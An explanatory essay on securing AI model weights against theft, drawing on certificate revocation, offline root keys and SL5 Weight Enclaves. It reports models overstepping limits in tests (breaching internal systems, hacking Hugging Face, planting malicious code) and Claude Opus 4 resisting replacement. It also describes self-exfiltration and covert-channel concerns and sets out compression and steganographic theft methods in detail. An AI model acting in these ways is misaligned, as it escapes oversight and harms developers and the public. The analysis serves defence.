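| Storm-0558 | Extracted, by unknown means | About a month after the first known use; nobody detected the theft itself | Microsoft invalidated the key in its own systems |

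### Revocation and shorter certificate lifetimes

Microsoft ran both the service that issued the tokens and the mail servers that accepted them, so it could withdraw trust by itself. But a certificate authority has to reach billions of other people's browsers. Industry rules require it to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain serious cases. Browsers check for revocation by consulting a published list or by querying the authority's server about a particular certificate, using the OCSP protocol.

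Checks for revoked certificates often fail when they matter most. An attacker who can redirect someone to a false website may also block the browser's request for the certificate's status. The browser then has to refuse the connection or proceed without a response. During the Comodo incident, Mozilla considered advising users to require a response every time, but this risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. The checks also work only if the certificate authority knows that a certificate is bad, and DigiNotar didn't know about the fraudulent Google certificate. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set out a timetable for ending OCSP, the protocol for these requests, and publishing only lists of revoked certificates.

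The industry's main response has been to make certificates expire sooner, because a browser can check an expiry date using only its own clock. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a schedule for cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 certificate authorities, with five abstaining. The first cut took effect on 15 March 2026, and DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stays a day below the limit to leave a margin. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* describes certificates so short-lived that they need no revocation information.

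If a thief copies a website's key at a random moment in its certificate's life and nobody notices, the certificate will remain valid for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days under the old limit on certificate lifetimes and about 24 under the new one. This estimate assumes that the website creates a new key each time it renews the certificate, which the limit does not guarantee.

Shorter-lived website certificates help little if the thief has an authority's own signing key, because the thief can sign new ones. Browser makers must then distrust the subordinate key or, if the root key itself was stolen, the root. The authority's legitimate customers all need new certificates, and people who don't update their browsers remain exposed. Removing a root is expensive and slow, but it eventually makes the stolen key useless for impersonating websites.

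### Why stolen weights keep working

A signature only has an effect when someone accepts it. In simplified form, a browser accepts a signature *s* on a message *m* if two conditions hold:

Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*) succeeds, and *pk* ∈ *T*

Here *T* is the set of public keys that the browser currently trusts, either directly or through a chain. A thief with the private key can always satisfy the first condition but does not control the second. Browser makers can remove *pk* from *T* without finding the thief or deleting any copy of the private key.

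Running a model involves no such condition. For weights *W* and an input *x*, the output is

*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*)

Anyone with *W*, the model's architecture and enough accelerators can calculate *y*. The thief doesn't need the developer to confirm that *W* is still valid, or a third party to accept the result before using it. The stolen copy will give the same answers even if the developer changes every password, replaces every key and withdraws the model from sale. It is also easy to duplicate, so even a successful raid on one data centre might leave another copy elsewhere.

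Stolen weights are therefore more like the State Department emails that Storm-0558 read than like the key it used to open the mailboxes. Microsoft could prevent further misuse by revoking the key, but it could not recover the emails already taken. With weights, nearly all the loss occurs when the thief completes a usable copy.

The theft of weights is also harder to detect than the theft of a signing key. A forged token has to reach Microsoft's servers, and a false certificate has to reach a victim's browser, so misuse of a signing key leaves evidence outside the thief's control. A state that runs a stolen model on an isolated network can avoid leaving such evidence. The developer might learn of the theft from its own logs or an informant, but it might also never find out.

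### Tracing a stolen copy

Developers could mark a model's outputs, behaviour or weights so that a stolen copy can be identified.

A common type of text watermark works during inference. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a favoured and an unfavoured half, and it slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens. Ordinary text should contain about half of each. If a passage of *n* tokens contains *g* favoured ones, a detector calculates

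*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance. The inference software adds this watermark, so a thief can avoid it by running the weights with other software. Developers can instead try to train the watermark into the weights, but the thief can weaken it by training the model further or paraphrasing its output.

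To create a behavioural fingerprint, a developer trains the model to give an unlikely answer to a secret prompt. If an online service gives the expected answers to several such prompts, its operator is very probably using the developer's model or one derived from it. The operator could filter out odd prompts or remove the behaviour by further training, but would find it hard to know whether any fingerprints were left.

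Investigators who obtain the suspect weights can run a stronger test by comparing them directly with the originals. Ordinary further training leaves most weights close to their original values, so the comparison can reveal a copy even after such training. A simple hash is inadequate because changing one weight changes the hash. A developer could also give each data centre a copy with tiny, distinctive changes, so that a recovered copy would show where the leak occurred. Neither method would identify a model that the thief had made by distillation, which means training a different model to imitate the stolen one's answers.

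These methods could be valuable against a company that sells access to a stolen model. However, they all require investigators to obtain the copy or its outputs. Even a conclusive match would only give someone else evidence to act on, without disabling the model.

### Legal action

A court could use that evidence to order a business to stop using the model or pay damages, or to order a hosting company to take the files down. Legal powers also help with the investigation. In the Storm-0558 case, the US government used them to obtain a disk image from the American company that hosted some of the intruders' infrastructure, less than a week after the State Department raised the alarm.

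The threat of a lawsuit probably matters most to companies with customers, assets and a reputation. It would matter much less to a foreign intelligence service, and RAND's two highest tiers of attacker consist mainly of states. Even a cooperative defendant can't prove that it has deleted every copy. If someone has published the weights, a court may be able to get them taken off well-known websites, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them privately.

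### Binding weights to particular hardware

A developer can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to approved accelerators. A key server would first require attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which device and software are running. A thief who copied only the encrypted file could not run the model without the key.

Encryption must protect the weights before and during the theft. Accelerators ordinarily need decrypted weights for inference, so a thief who copies them from memory then gets them unencrypted. Replacing the key afterwards doesn't stop a thief who has both the old file and the old key, because the developer can re-encrypt only its own copies.

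A more ambitious design would make the model's calculations depend on a secret in each chip. The weights might be stored in a scrambled form that only an approved chip could use correctly. A thief would then have to extract the secret from a chip, work out the scrambling from the weights, or repair the model by further training. This could take considerable effort, but the thief could work in private for years, and the developer could not update the protection on the stolen copy.

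### Newer models and the value of an old copy

A stolen frontier model should lose much of its commercial value as it goes out of date, even if it never stops working. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a rival could train an equivalent model two years after the theft with about an eighth of the original computing power. The theft would still have given the rival the model two years earlier, but the saving in training costs would keep shrinking.

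This resembles a short certificate lifetime, because the developer only has to protect each model while a thief would gain much from it. Unlike a certificate, which expires on a fixed date, a stolen model loses value at a rate that depends on how fast the whole industry advances. It also keeps its abilities, so if it can help someone find flaws in software or plan a crime today, it can do the same in two years. Whether that is still dangerous depends on how much defences have improved. The thief may also improve the model or steal its successor.

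### Why prevention has to do more of the work

A simple calculation shows how this changes the priorities. Suppose the probability of theft in a given year is *p*, and a thief causes harm at a steady rate *h* for as long as the stolen item works, a period *t*. The expected harm is

*E* = *p* × *h* × *t*

The owner of a signing key can reduce either *p* or *t*. If it discovers and revokes stolen keys in five days rather than fifty, it cuts the expected harm by nine-tenths, even if it prevents no thefts. Faster recovery usually helps, although real harm doesn't build up at a steady rate and a spy may take the best material on the first day.

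For weights, *t* is the whole useful life of the model, and the developer can do little to shorten it once the thief has a complete copy. To get the same nine-tenths reduction, the developer must make theft ten times less likely or hold *h* down through evidence, lawsuits and better defences in the outside world. Certificate authorities make a similar judgement when they keep the root key offline, because it is so disruptive to replace, and leave subordinate keys online. Replacing weights is less effective than replacing a root key, because a new model does not disable the old one.

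Detection is still useful both during and after a theft. An alarm during the transfer may let the developer stop it before the thief has enough of the model to run, although compressing the weights could shorten the time available. After a completed theft, the developer can investigate and close the route before the thief takes the next model, and an early warning gives governments and software companies time to prepare for misuse. The State Department's alert came about a month after the first known intrusion and was still early enough for Microsoft to shut Storm-0558 out. An alert after a month would probably come too late to recover stolen weights, so systems that detect exfiltration also need to be able to block it.

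## Why can the weights not stay offline while something lesser does the daily work?

Certificate authorities prevent the theft of a root key mainly by keeping it offline. This works because a single signature made with the root key gives a subordinate key the authority to do the daily work. A model's ability can't be transferred by a signature, so the system that answers users' questions has to run the valuable weights themselves.

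### Why a key can delegate and a model cannot

To certify a subordinate key, the root HSM computes

*c* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*pk′*, *d*))

Here *sk* is the root private key, *pk′* is the subordinate public key, and *d* stands for the expiry date and other terms. The subordinate private key is needed to sign every new message, but *c* stays the same for months or years, so nobody needs *sk* again until *c* expires or the authority revokes it.

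A model has no equivalent of the certificate *c*. It calculates every token from its weights *W* and the text so far, so it needs *W* to answer every user, and no short file can replace *W*. A certificate works because browser makers have agreed to accept the subordinate key's signatures, but no such agreement can make a weaker model find the error in a program.

Even if a developer found smaller weights *W′* that answered every question as well as *W*, a thief would want *W′* just as much, so the smaller file would need the same protection. A subordinate key, by contrast, signs website certificates as well as the root could, but losing it is much less damaging because the authority can revoke it.

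ICANN also rarely needs to use its root key because it signs nine sets of keys in advance for each quarter. A developer could similarly have an offline model write answers in advance, but the developer would have to guess the questions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and users often attach their own documents.

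Working in advance is more practical when the developer chooses the questions. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Mills (2026) mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A proof remains useful after the model that found it is switched off. A developer could run such a project on an isolated network for a few weeks and copy only the results off it.

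Even then, the model would be offline in a weaker sense than a root key, which spends nearly all its time switched off in a safe. A developer can use a model that is disconnected from networks, but it must be running, and while it runs its unencrypted weights are exposed to dishonest staff, physical intruders and sabotaged hardware.

### Constant use and many copies

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* dates the first DNS root ceremony to June 2010, and ceremony 63 took place in November 2026. The root key signs nine sets of keys a quarter, or roughly 36 in a normal year. A model uses its weights several hundred times to write one answer of a few hundred words, about as many times as the root key is used in a decade. Root signing can also be delayed. IANA reserved an extra day in case the August 2026 ceremony could not go ahead, and a day's delay would not have affected anyone looking up a website.

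Most commercial models have to be available online at all times, and RAND treats this as a basic constraint on how far a developer can isolate the weights. A popular service also needs more than one copy. For example, if each copy occupies 16 accelerators and the developer assigns 80,000 to the service, 5,000 complete copies are in memory. The developer will usually spread these copies over several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies with their own staff.

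Several other kinds of work need the model too:

| Work | Access it needs | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | All the weights in memory, day and night | Copies at every site, serving software, operators |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose | Reading and changing the weights | Training software and a full new set of weights for each version |
| Evaluation of abilities and safety | Often only the answers, but some tests need a version without its usual safeguards | Testers, their tools and sometimes outside organisations |
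| Interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its answers | The weights and the intermediate results of the calculation | Researchers who write and run new code all the time |

As a result, copies of the weights accumulate. At RAND's second security level, researchers may copy weights to another server for their own work, and the developer may not be tracking all of these copies. RAND's third level allows weights to be stored in only a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production. In May 2025, Thiergart said some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to end this.

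Suppose each site has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With two sites, as ICANN has for its root key, the chance of at least one theft is about 2%. With ten sites it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A thousand copies in one building add much less risk than a thousand copies in separate buildings, because they share the same guards and network. But sites are rarely equally secure, and a thief who steals one badly protected research copy has the weights no matter how well the other copies are protected.

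### Serving a smaller model

The obvious candidate for a subordinate is a smaller model trained by distillation to imitate the strong model's answers. The developer puts only the smaller model online. Distillation is about as close as a developer can get to a signing ceremony, because the strong model works for a limited period, on prompts the developer has chosen, and needs no internet connection.

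If the developer keeps the full model offline and serves a smaller, distilled one, an intruder who takes over the public servers will find only the smaller weights. This is a real gain, but the developer cannot revoke those weights either, and the closer the small model comes to the full one, the more the thief gets. Serving a much weaker model would protect more, but customers will compare it with what competitors offer and may leave.

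This arrangement mostly delays a thief. If the served model is about as capable as the developer's best model of a year ago, someone who steals it is about a year behind. That delay could be valuable if the strong model can find software flaws, because other companies would have a year to repair them. After that year, the next small model the developer serves will probably be as capable as the strong model it was protecting.

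Developers can also restrict what a released model does. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. If a developer imposes such a limit by filtering requests to one shared model, the public servers still hold weights with the full capability, and a thief can run them without the filters. Serving the public a separately trained model that lacks the capability would protect that capability better, though a thief might be able to restore some of it by further training.

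### Giving people answers but no weights

Another approach keeps the strong model in use but puts it behind an interface. At RAND's third security level, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. The public sends text and receives tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. One takes the lists of numbers that represent a text and returns the final layer's results. The other takes gradients for that layer, which indicate how its results should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input.

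Such an interface is hard to get right. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time lets a user extract every weight by calling it repeatedly. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function they like and see the loss. An engineer could define the loss as the value of one chosen weight, read it, and do the same for the rest.

RAND's third level limits more flexible access to small groups:

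- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a cap on how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- At most 20 may make copies.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND believes restricted interfaces ease the conflict because they let more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

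Interpretability research is hard to do under this approach. Many popular research and debugging tools are designed for full access to the weights, so they don't meet RAND's requirements for an interface. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would let the research continue inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network segment for systems with direct access to protected weights, but would ban interactive coding there. A researcher who now tries a line of code, looks at the result and changes the line would have to put each version through testing and signing.

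An interface gives the developer something like the main benefit of an HSM, because people can use the model without possessing it. But it does not create a subordinate that could do the daily work while the weights stay offline. The complete weights still run on machines behind the interface, and an intruder who controls those machines can bypass it. The model's answers also reveal some of its ability to anyone who collects enough of them.

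### Keeping the strongest model for internal use

A developer can also keep its strongest model from the public. Mills reported in November 2026 that people at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the sources wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics.

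The SL5 draft describes a setup that suits this policy. The most sensitive models run inside Weight Enclaves, on a wider network with no outside connection, so customers cannot reach them. To reduce the data leaving an enclave, the strong model can write a high-level plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. If the plan takes 2,000 tokens and the work takes two million, the weaker models produce 99.9% of the output.

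This division of labour looks a lot like that between a root key and its subordinates, since the weaker models do most of the work and their loss would matter less. But the strong model can base its plan only on the information it has at the time. When an experiment gives an odd result, someone has to show it to the strong model and ask for a new plan. Harder research will require this more often, whereas no certificate is too difficult for a subordinate key to sign.

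Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5. In the draft she and her colleagues published in 2026, it continues on the isolated network, but the developer stops serving those models to the public. They expect this to become less costly as AI does more of the research, because more of a frontier model's value would then come from use inside the company than from customers. They may be right, but today the arrangement would be expensive for a developer that depends on selling access to its best model.

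A developer can use a model heavily without releasing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out by itself. The weights of such a model are in memory for much of the day, and many employees depend on it. Keeping the model internal removes the route through public servers, but it leaves the routes through the developer's staff, suppliers and buildings, which a state intelligence service is best equipped to use. The plans that leave the enclave are also valuable, and the SL5 draft counts a protected model's outputs among the assets an attacker might steal.

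An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company argued that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model as well as its releases. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

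### A running model can act

Anthropic's reply also points to a difference between keys and models that is unrelated to theft by outsiders. A private key is a number that cannot start anything by itself. A model only produces tokens, but developers often connect it to software that runs some of those tokens as commands, with the software's own permissions, and feeds the results back into the model.

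Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several cases in which models misused this kind of access. During testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, as Mills notes, so withholding them from release would not have prevented it.

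The SL5 draft describes models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a "distinct form of insider threat". It contains no measures aimed specifically at them, because Thiergart and her colleagues expect defences against states to address many of the same risks. For example, the draft requires code that a protected model writes for an experiment to run with limited privileges in a confined environment outside the Weight Enclave, so the model's commands never run on the machines that hold its weights.

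This protection weakens if the model also helps write or review the software that goes into the enclave. The draft requires testing and signing for that software, but reviewers could miss a flaw that a very capable model had hidden. Thiergart and her colleagues suggest that an advanced model might also be able to send covert messages by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware, which is one reason they require shielded racks. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no containment system would hold a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

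The incidents so far are weaker evidence about theft of weights. Many took place in cybersecurity tests, where hacking is part of the task, and breaking out of a test environment is much easier than moving an entire model off an isolated network. But they show that a developer cannot assume a model will stay within its intended permissions. The developer therefore has to consider whether the model might help a thief, which HSM designers have never had to consider about a key.

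### What a developer can keep in a safe

A developer can store weights that nobody is using in much the same way as an offline root key. Backups are the best candidates because the developer needs them only if a fire or an attack destroys the working copies. Until then, they can stay encrypted on disconnected drives in a guarded room. Since a backup should never change, the developer can use a hash to check that nobody has altered it.

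Training software also saves many checkpoints, which are complete snapshots of the weights, so that a failure does not waste weeks of work. Most are of little use once training ends. Researchers may want a few to study how an ability developed, and those can go into storage. Deleting the rest is safer than storing them, because any remaining copy could be stolen.

Developers may have reasons not to delete a finished model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make past models available again. Anthropic calls preserving the weights a low-cost step, while the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

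One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that less drastic retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Its other reasons were research on older models, the users who value them and, more speculatively, the models' own welfare.

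The promise means Anthropic's store of old weights will keep growing and need protection for decades. An old model is probably worth less to a thief than a current one, but many of them in one room make a more attractive target. Encrypting each model with its own key would limit the damage if one key were lost.

Cold storage protects a model fully only if no other copy is running. If thousands of accelerators are serving the model, locking up a backup protects that backup but leaves the copies in use exposed. Retiring a model doesn't always take it out of service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but continued to offer it to all paying users of its Claude website and, on request, to software developers.

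## How does the size of the weights change the problem?

A developer has to protect a working model's weights on the machines that run them. The size of the weights makes this harder because no existing HSM could hold or use them. But it also makes them slower to steal than a key, because a thief may need weeks or months to copy them over a slow connection.

### Too large for an HSM

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte P-256 private key. Some real models are probably larger. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model similar to GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

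HSMs that store their keys internally usually have tens of megabytes of space for them. A developer would need about 31,000 modules with 32 megabytes each to store one copy of the 1-terabyte model. Other HSMs keep encrypted keys on the host computer's disk and load each one when an application needs it. This works well for a key, which loads almost instantly, but a model needs a large part of its weights for every token.

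The memory traffic of inference is

traffic = weights used per token × bytes per weight × tokens per second

Suppose the model, like many current designs, uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, say 50 billion out of a trillion. At 8 bits per weight, the accelerators read 50 gigabytes from memory per token. Generating one user's answer at 50 tokens a second therefore requires reading 2.5 terabytes a second.

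A fast general-purpose HSM makes about 20,000 P-256 signatures a second. Each signature takes a 32-byte hash as input and produces 64 bytes of output, so about 2 megabytes a second pass through the device. The single answer requires more than a million times that rate. Loading the weights from outside would not work either, because a full-width PCIe 5.0 slot, a common connection for a plug-in board, carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, and the answer would require 40 such slots.

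Developers reduce the traffic per user by batching, which means reading each weight once and using it for many users' tokens. Batching helps less when different tokens need different weights. If 1,000 users' tokens together need all the weights at every step, the accelerators read 1 terabyte 50 times a second. That is only 1 gigabyte per token, a fiftieth of the unbatched figure, but the total is 50 terabytes a second, so the hardware still has to be far faster than an HSM.

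The weights also don't fit in one accelerator. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a fifth of the model, so each running copy occupies at least six chips, and data passes between them constantly. The developer therefore has to defend whole racks of equipment and their cables, while a root key's owner has one small sealed device to defend at each site. The developer also makes large transfers as part of its normal work. Sending a new version to ten data centres moves 10 terabytes, so a thief's copy may be hard to distinguish from an authorised one.

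### How long a theft takes

The time *t* needed to copy a file of size *S* over a connection with an outbound rate *r* is

*t* = *S* / *r*

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Outbound rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | Under a millionth of a second | 13 minutes |
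| 1 gigabit a second | Under a millionth of a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About a quarter of a millisecond | 93 days |
| 1 bit a second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |

No useful computer system is slow enough to protect a key this way. A thief who can make a machine's fan or power consumption leak one bit a second has the key in about four minutes, so an HSM has to prevent even tiny leaks. A developer can tolerate small leaks of weights if the total stays well below the size of the model. If the weights are encrypted, this tolerance does not extend to the key that decrypts them, because the key is small.

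The developer can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Unlike an alarm, a cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it. It also gives staff more time to notice. To make the theft of 1 terabyte take a year, the developer would need to set the cap at about 250,000 bits a second.

A network cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out. Copying 1 terabyte to a portable drive at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, and the drive fits in a pocket. The developer still needs guards, searches and locked equipment.

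### Legitimate traffic sets a minimum

A cap on outgoing data also has to be high enough for the service to send its answers to users. A token takes about 16 bits if the system sends its number in the vocabulary rather than its spelling, so a popular service that produces a million tokens a second sends 16 megabits a second. At that rate, sending 1 terabyte takes 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

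If a thief replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, users would complain and the theft would be noticed at once. Using only 1% of the traffic would take about 19 months but would be much harder to notice. The cap would not detect either theft, because it limits the amount of data regardless of what the data contain.

A developer can lower the minimum by sending less data. Brown and colleagues credit Greenblatt (2024) with proposing to limit uploads to what customers need and to compress the model's outputs first. Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If these make up 80% of the tokens and stay on the protected machines, the cap can be one-fifth as large.

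A cap on outbound data protects the weights less as a service gains users, because ten times as many users need about ten times the outbound rate while the weights stay the same size. The developer can divide the users among several sites and set a lower cap at each, but must then protect a complete copy of the weights at every site.

### Compressing the weights before stealing them

The thief can also shorten the transfer by making the file smaller. Developers already compress weights for inference, often by a factor of two or four from a 16-bit original. Stronger compression usually makes the answers worse or slows the model down. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief can compress the weights further than a developer can, because the stolen file does not have to run in its compressed form, and the thief only needs to be able to repair it later.

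Their method has three steps:

1. Software divides each layer's weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. It then replaces each group with the number of the closest entry in the codebook.
2. The software subtracts this approximation from the original weights and compresses the remaining error in the same way, repeating the step up to four times. It also stores a scaling factor for each group.
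3. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights at full size and trains them further, first on ordinary text and then, for a model that follows instructions, on examples of instructions and answers.

The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights. The researchers repaired each compressed version with one billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the seven trillion used to train the original. They compared the results with those of AQLM, a leading compression method designed for inference. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

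| Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM | Prediction loss after repair (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | Not applicable | 3.28 |
| 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 |
| 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 |

Random weights scored only 25.6 after the same repair training, so the thief cannot get the model's knowledge from the repair data and has to steal it in the compressed file.

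Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression without reduced performance, which is slightly too favourable. The compression is closer to 14-fold. The test score fell by only 1.6 points, but the prediction loss rose by 0.41, which means the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The model had lost some ability but would still be useful to a thief.

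The evidence for larger models is mixed. Qwen2-7B, with about seven billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 on MMLU when compressed to 1.5 bits per weight. The researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, so more training might have recovered more. For Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger, they suggest that 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, may be possible. That estimate is based on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, and nobody repaired and tested the model. It is a reason for concern about frontier models, which are larger still, but it does not show that a thief could compress one this far.

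For the trillion-weight model, compression would change the transfer times as follows:

| Bits per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 16 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 5.8 days | 93 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 20 hours | 13 days |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 gigabytes | Under 2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 28 hours |

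A developer that calculates its cap from the size of the file on its own disks could therefore overestimate the time available by a factor of seven, or possibly much more.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long it would take to steal weights from a public service. They assume the intruder has already reached unencrypted weights on a server but cannot get into the building. The developer caps the outbound rate and inspects outgoing traffic, so everything that leaves has to look like a normal answer. The intruder creates or takes over user accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to those accounts, a technique called steganography. For example, the choice between two equally suitable words can carry one bit.

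The time in days is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the intruder uses, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The researchers put *M* at 28.8 trillion bits and *c* at 1/32. They assume at most 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of at most a tenth. If the developer has a constant chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the intruder succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1%. With the largest permitted values of *N* and *s*, the formulas give:

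| What an average user receives daily | Bits per user per day | Full weights: time and chance of success | Compressed weights: time and chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of audio | 243 million | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.4 hours, over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

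The intruder in this scenario hides data in only one five-thousandth of the service's output, so a cap that allows normal traffic would not stop the theft. The cap is still useful because it forces the intruder to use this slow channel. Without a cap or inspection, the intruder could copy out the uncompressed weights in 48 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

These times are rough estimates. The 32-fold compression is slightly stronger than the strongest level in the Qwen2-1.5B test, which lowered the MMLU score by eight points. The model also leaves out the chance that a faster theft is easier to detect, and that staff might notice the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's own servers. The daily detection rate is a guess, but compression would still matter if detection were much better. With a 5% chance of detection each day, an intruder using text and images would steal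 the full weights 0.2% of the time and the compressed weights 83% of the time.

### Defences against a slow theft

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. To make them harder to compress, they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, since less regular numbers take more bits to describe. This made the compressed weights only 3% to 10% larger, so a transfer that took 3.7 days would take about four.

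A second idea, which they attribute to Shlegeris (2023), is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. Part of a language model multiplies two matrices together, *A* and *B*. The developer can pick any invertible matrix *R* and replace them with *AR* and *R*⁻¹*B*, because

(*AR*)(*R*⁻¹*B*) = *AB*

Changing *R* regularly is meant to keep a thief from combining pieces stolen on different days, but the product *AB* stays the same, and a thief can use it to convert the pieces to a common form. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered useful weights after only tens of training steps. Recovering an entire model this way seemed much harder. A thief could also avoid the problem by saving a complete compressed snapshot on a compromised machine and sending it out gradually.

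The researchers prefer a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was running. They spread a 128-bit message over one layer in a tenth of a second on a single accelerator, and could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But this was a mild test, because a thief repairing a compressed model might train it on a billion tokens, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

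Changes to the surrounding system could slow the thief more. The weights can be sent out fastest when the service sends images, audio or video, but a language model does not have to produce these itself. The researchers suggest running it on separate servers that can send only text to the image and voice generators. An intruder on the language model's servers could then send data out only as text, and even the compressed weights would take about 188 days to steal instead of minutes or hours.

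### Weight Enclaves and hardware caps

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes a cap on outbound data a central defence. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, the isolated segment that holds the weights. An intruder with full control of the servers could change a software limit but could not speed up a physically slow connection. The draft describes this as a hard cap that limits the damage even if monitoring fails.

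Under the draft, each developer would calculate its own cap from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take attackers unacceptably long. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit group behind the draft, updated it in June, when it was still at version 0.1.

The plan assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls if they are not. This assumption is easier to meet in a Weight Enclave than on a commercial service, because models in the enclave do not serve the public. Suppose an enclave sends 10,000 tokens (160,000 bits) a second to the rest of the developer's network. At that rate, stealing the 1-terabyte model would take about 19 months. It would take 83 days if the model were compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, and a week at 0.1 bits per weight.

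Attackers in RAND's top tier can spend several years on one operation, so even 19 months might not be long enough. To stretch the theft of the 144-gigabyte version to three years, the developer would have to limit the whole enclave to about 760 tokens a second. That is enough for some short research plans and summaries, but not for hundreds of people and programs using the model at once.

The draft suggests that developers could send less data out of the enclave by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or moving systems that need a lot of data inside. However, each additional system inside the enclave is another possible route to the weights.

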